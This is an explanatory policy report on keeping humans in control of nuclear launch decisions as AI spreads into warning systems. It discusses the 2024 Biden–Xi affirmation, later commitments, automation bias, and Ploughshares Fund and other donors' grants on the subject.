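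Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automating launches, citing false alarms, hacking and the lack of real data on nuclear war to train a system on. They also mention the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped out around a trillion dollars of stock market value within minutes. The market recovered, but nobody could undo a mistaken launch. Submarines at sea give the United States a safer way to guarantee retaliation because they could survive a first strike, though someone with the authority to order retaliation would also have to survive.

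The experiments give supporters of a ban a reason to look beyond American law. If automated threats work, a government planning an invasion has a motive to build a system that can carry them out, and Congress can't stop a foreign government from doing so. Russia told other governments in 2026 that human judgment plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces, but that is also a statement of policy.

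## The Biden–Xi affirmation of November 2024 and what followed

Ploughshares Fund does not appear to have published a response when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed on 16 November 2024 that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The closest thing to one is Alexander Heffner's television interview with the Fund's president, Emma Belcher. PBS's *Stopping Nuclear Inevitability* (2025) aired four months after the affirmation, but they had recorded it in 2024. An earlier Ploughshares grant list includes funding for a series of PBS interviews on nuclear threats, and the Fund republished this one in its online Story Center.

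Heffner's last question was about AI. Belcher thought AI might reveal preparations for an attack earlier than people can now, expose secret weapons programs and help check whether countries were keeping arms control agreements. But she expected it to further shorten already short decision times, and to produce more false positives because it would sift so much more data. She thought the idea of a machine deciding to launch was probably what terrified many people most. She cited a statement by the United States, France and Britain that a human would always be in the loop for that decision.

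She did not mention China's promise, perhaps because they recorded the interview before China made it. She also did not ask for anything more on AI. Earlier in the interview, she had urged the United States to declare that it would never use nuclear weapons first and to keep pressing Russia and China for talks even when relations were bad.

### What Biden and Xi affirmed

The two presidents met in Lima during a summit of Pacific Rim countries. According to the White House statement quoted in Bangkok Post's *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully.

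Both governments included the sentence about nuclear weapons in their readouts, their published summaries of the meeting. Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior director for arms control at the National Security Council, said on ChinaTalk's podcast *Nukes and AI* that getting the same sentence into two readouts counts as a win in arms control with China, but "I wouldn't call it an agreement".

Even this affirmation took a couple of years of work. Before Biden and Xi met in November 2023, hopes were high for a joint statement on AI, and one expert told Breaking Defense (2023) that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" on keeping AI away from nuclear weapons. The meeting instead produced a plan for talks on AI risk and safety.

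In September 2024, officials from nearly 100 countries met in Seoul for a summit on military AI and produced a "Blueprint for Action". Fortune (2024) reported that it called for "human control and involvement for all actions" concerning nuclear weapons use, and that it was not legally binding. About 60 countries adopted it. China attended the summit but did not adopt the blueprint, and the White House had previously disclosed another Chinese refusal to commit to limits, according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*.

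So Xi's assent two months later was a real change. Chris McGuire, who worked on the issue at the White House, told ChinaTalk that China is rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy.

The wording may help explain why China accepted the Lima sentence but not the Seoul text. The Seoul text covers "all actions" concerning nuclear use, which could include assessing a warning or preparing strike options, while the Lima sentence covers only "the decision". Vaddi called the Lima sentence much simpler and less expansive than the US policy of 2022. But the Seoul document dealt with military AI in general, so China may have objected to some other part of it.

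### What the affirmation leaves out

Neither president defined "human control" or "the decision", and the second omission could matter as much as the first. Vaddi imagines a president who approves a strike on an enemy's nuclear forces while autonomous weapons are already waiting in the region. The weapons then find and hit their own targets without anyone approving each strike. It is unclear whether the president's initial decision would satisfy the affirmation. Vaddi emphasizes that no US nuclear delivery system has this kind of autonomy, and he was thinking about 30 years ahead.

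McGuire would settle the question with another clear rule, one against fully autonomous nuclear weapons. He thinks they would add little to a country's strength because "all bets are off" once nuclear war has begun. He says Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone, has worried US officials partly because of the risk of accidental use. Russia was not a party to the affirmation.

The affirmation also has no means of verification. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether software or an officer judged that an attack was under way. Vaddi points out that checking compliance would require each country to understand how the other is integrating AI into its military, which both keep secret. They could still describe their procedures to each other in general terms, such as who has to confirm a warning and what evidence that person sees. This would not prove compliance,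 but it would give the two countries a shared understanding of what the affirmation means.

Nor does the affirmation have any legal force. Either government can drop it without breaking a treaty or even giving notice.

### Later commitments

Governments have made several such promises since 2022, and they differ a good deal in how much they cover.

| Date | Who | What stays with people | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
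| 2022 | United States | Actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions | National policy |
| 2022 | Britain and France | Their own versions of the US promise | National policy |
| September 2024 | About 60 countries, without China | "All actions" concerning nuclear use | Nonbinding declaration |
| November 2024 | United States and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | One sentence in two readouts |
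| May 2026 | United States | Much the same as in 2022 | National policy |
| November 2026 | United States and China, according to a US official | Some part in all military decisions made with AI | Spoken account |

The US restatement of May 2026 was useful mainly because it came from a different administration, which could have narrowed the promise to the Lima wording but kept the broader version.

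Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this commitment. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without describing any. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

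Bessent's version would be broader than the 2024 affirmation because it also covers conventional weapons. But being "involved" in a decision is less than controlling it, and without a written text, officials in each country can give their own account of the talks. The sentence from Lima is still the two governments' firmest statement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

### Automation bias

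Critics of these promises mostly agree with them but have other concerns about AI. In July 2026, a guest on a Lawfare podcast had spoken to several former heads of Strategic Command, who were all adamant about keeping a human in the loop. "But that isn't really the issue," the guest said, because AI was spreading through the larger nuclear system, into threat identification and decision support. The scholarly article *Computer says, “war”?* (2026) likewise sets aside a future superintelligence that escapes human control and addresses a more mundane concern about decisions to go to war.

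Automation bias is the main reason to doubt that a person at the end of the process will catch a machine's mistake. Even a diligent, sensible officer who has watched a system get thousands of routine calls right has good reason to trust it. Checking its answer takes time, and under pressure the officer may read ambiguous evidence as support for what the screen already shows. Overruling the system is also isolating, because wrongly dismissing a real attack would be catastrophic.

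A warning system's accuracy can mislead people. Suppose a system never misses a real attack and raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand. Its makers could call it 99.9 percent accurate. If the chance of a surprise attack on any given day is one in a million, then over a million days the system would report about one real attack and a thousand false ones. Any single alarm would have about a one in a thousand chance of being right, not the 99.9 percent chance an officer might assume. These numbers are invented, but when attacks are extremely rare, even a very good system's alarms are mostly false.

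In a crisis, the chance of an attack on a given day might rise to one in a thousand. The same alarm would then be correct about half the time, even though the officer's screen would look the same. Someone has to supply that context, which a person who defers to the machine will not do.

Adding more people helps less than it seems to. If two officers each miss one false alarm in ten and judge independently, both miss only one in a hundred. If the second officer accepts whatever the first officer and the system agree on, both miss one in ten.

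Experiments suggest that some people defer more than others. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave about 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task with suggestions from either an AI or a human. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which leveled off among people who knew the most. Warning crews should therefore be trained properly, since a short introduction to a new system might leave them most prone to this bias. But the participants were members of the public with far less at stake than nuclear war, so the study can't show how often a trained crew would make mistakes.

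In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), the psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin argue that current AI could amplify leaders' mental blind spots, speed up escalation and swamp them with information. A president affected in these ways would still control the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Biden and Xi affirmed a human should, but might make a worse decision than without the AI.

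None of this rules out using AI in warning systems. McGuire calls the view that AI should stay out of them "profoundly wrong" and expects it to help greatly with early warning and detection. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes that early-warning systems are already partly automated, and better AI could improve how they process and verify information. Shanahan observes that many experts who fear AI will destabilize relations between nuclear states also see ways it could stabilize them. Vaddi thinks faster detection might give a president a few more minutes, enough to consider waiting out an attack before responding.

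Those minutes would be valuable if the president could use them to decide. Commanders might use the time to gather more evidence, or they might come to expect a faster decision, and either would be consistent with a promise to keep a human in the loop.

### Was it too easy a promise?

Christopher Ford, who oversaw nonproliferation policy at the State Department in Trump's first term, thinks Biden and Xi dealt only with "low-hanging fruit". In New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, he calls the declaration "a pretty easy one to make", because fully autonomous nuclear weapons were never very likely. He argues that the decision to launch nuclear weapons is the one national leaders would be least willing to hand to a machine.

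Good evidence supports his view. When McGuire proposed in mid-2021 that the United States rule out AI for nuclear decisions, he remembers Pentagon officials finding the idea odd and asking why anyone would do that. He believes the promise got into the 2022 policy partly because they had more important things to argue about. According to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called the Lima affirmation "an important statement", but it did not come from fear that either country was about to give AI control.

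Still, Ford's argument is stronger about the content of the promise than about the diplomacy. American officials needed a couple of years to get the promise, which they would not have if it had been easy for China to give. Some governments might also want an automated launch system after all. The Soviet Union built most of one, and the experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that automating a nuclear threat can make it more believable. It is better for leaders to reject the idea while few of them want it than after one has built such a system and come to rely on it.

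Sullivan valued the affirmation partly as a sign that the two countries could manage risks while competing, which is the best case for it as a first step. Officials who want to discuss warning systems can now start from a sentence that both leaders have accepted. But for two years neither government published anything about nuclear weapons that built on it. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. This at least gives the two governments a place to build on the affirmation.

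In a July 2026 declaration on AI and nuclear weapons, The Elders, a group of former leaders and the Fund's partner in its women's security network, asked states to lower alert levels, extend decision time, move away from launching on warning and keep cyberattacks off nuclear command systems. This list is much longer than the Lima sentence, and its first three requests are much harder for governments to accept because they would change how nuclear forces operate.

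### The Fund's grants on China

The Fund has paid for a fair amount of work on the questions Biden and Xi left open, though without reference to AI. Its Paul Olum grants go to individual experts, and three in a row went to research on China, according to Ploughshares' *Celebrating Ten Years of the Paul Olum Grant Fund* (2025). David Santoro studied Chinese approaches to arms control. Fiona Cunningham used Chinese-language sources and interviews in East Asia to study why China is expanding its arsenal, according to Ploughshares' *Annual Report 2023* (2024).

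The work of the third, Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, bears most directly on human control. The Fund supported his research on whether China might shift to launch under attack, along with a related meeting and work with policymakers. Such a shift would not break the Lima affirmation, but it could leave China's leaders only minutes to check a warning and would make them depend far more on their warning system. Zhao has since taken up AI publicly, sitting on a July 2026 panel about its use in nuclear weapon systems (pictured in Kimball (2026), *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*).

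Other grants supported dialogue between Americans and Chinese. The Fund's earlier grant list includes a Track II dialogue (unofficial talks between experts and former officials) run by the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, with a tabletop exercise in which participants act out a crisis. The Fund also supported a US–China working group at Foreign Policy for America. In the year to June 2025, it gave the Quincy Institute $65,000 to promote talks among the United States, China and the two Koreas, according to Ploughshares. By December 2026, its grant list included expert meetings in Geneva to prepare for Track II talks with Russia and China, and the distribution of a paper on China's nuclear expansion.

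Informal talks suit this subject because retired officials can discuss how they would want the other side to handle an ambiguous alarm, while serving officials are unlikely to explain their warning procedures in formal negotiations. It is not public whether AI came up in any of the talks the Fund supported.

### Who pays for work on AI in nuclear command

None of the grant descriptions on the Fund's current or earlier list mentions AI or nuclear command systems. The Fund may have supported related work indirectly through its grant for a new Global Risk program at the Federation of American Scientists. That program published *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* in March 2026, but the grant description doesn't show that the Fund chose to pay for this research.

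Other donors have explicitly funded work on the subject. Carnegie Corporation of New York gave the Institute for Security and Technology, a research group in California, $400,000 for an "AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator" to teach AI and nuclear policy specialists about each other's fields. Vaddi's remarks suggest a need for this. He admits that he can't keep up with McGuire when they discuss what AI can do for Vaddi's own area of work, and he thinks the same is true of much of the nuclear policy community.

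Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, supports the same institute's research on how AI might enter nuclear command systems. The institute announced the project two weeks before the Lima meeting, in *IST Launching New Initiative with Support from Longview Philanthropy* (2024). A year later it added working groups on competition between countries, foreign views, technical trends and norms, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, has also funded work in this area. Vaddi credits it with pressing the question of how transparent and reliable AI in nuclear command would be.

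The Arms Control Association, a regular grantee of the Fund, is a partner in the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* project. The project responds to a call from another donor, Carnegie Corporation, and aims to produce a set of specific options for making AI safer in nuclear operations. The Fund gave the association $125,000 for general work on nuclear policy in the year to June 2025.

The Fund may have left the subject to others partly because of money. In April 2025, a consortium led by Carnegie Corporation pledged $10.2 million over two years for nuclear expertise, with AI among its priorities, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). The Fund's grants across all subjects totaled about $7.5 million over the two years to June 2025.
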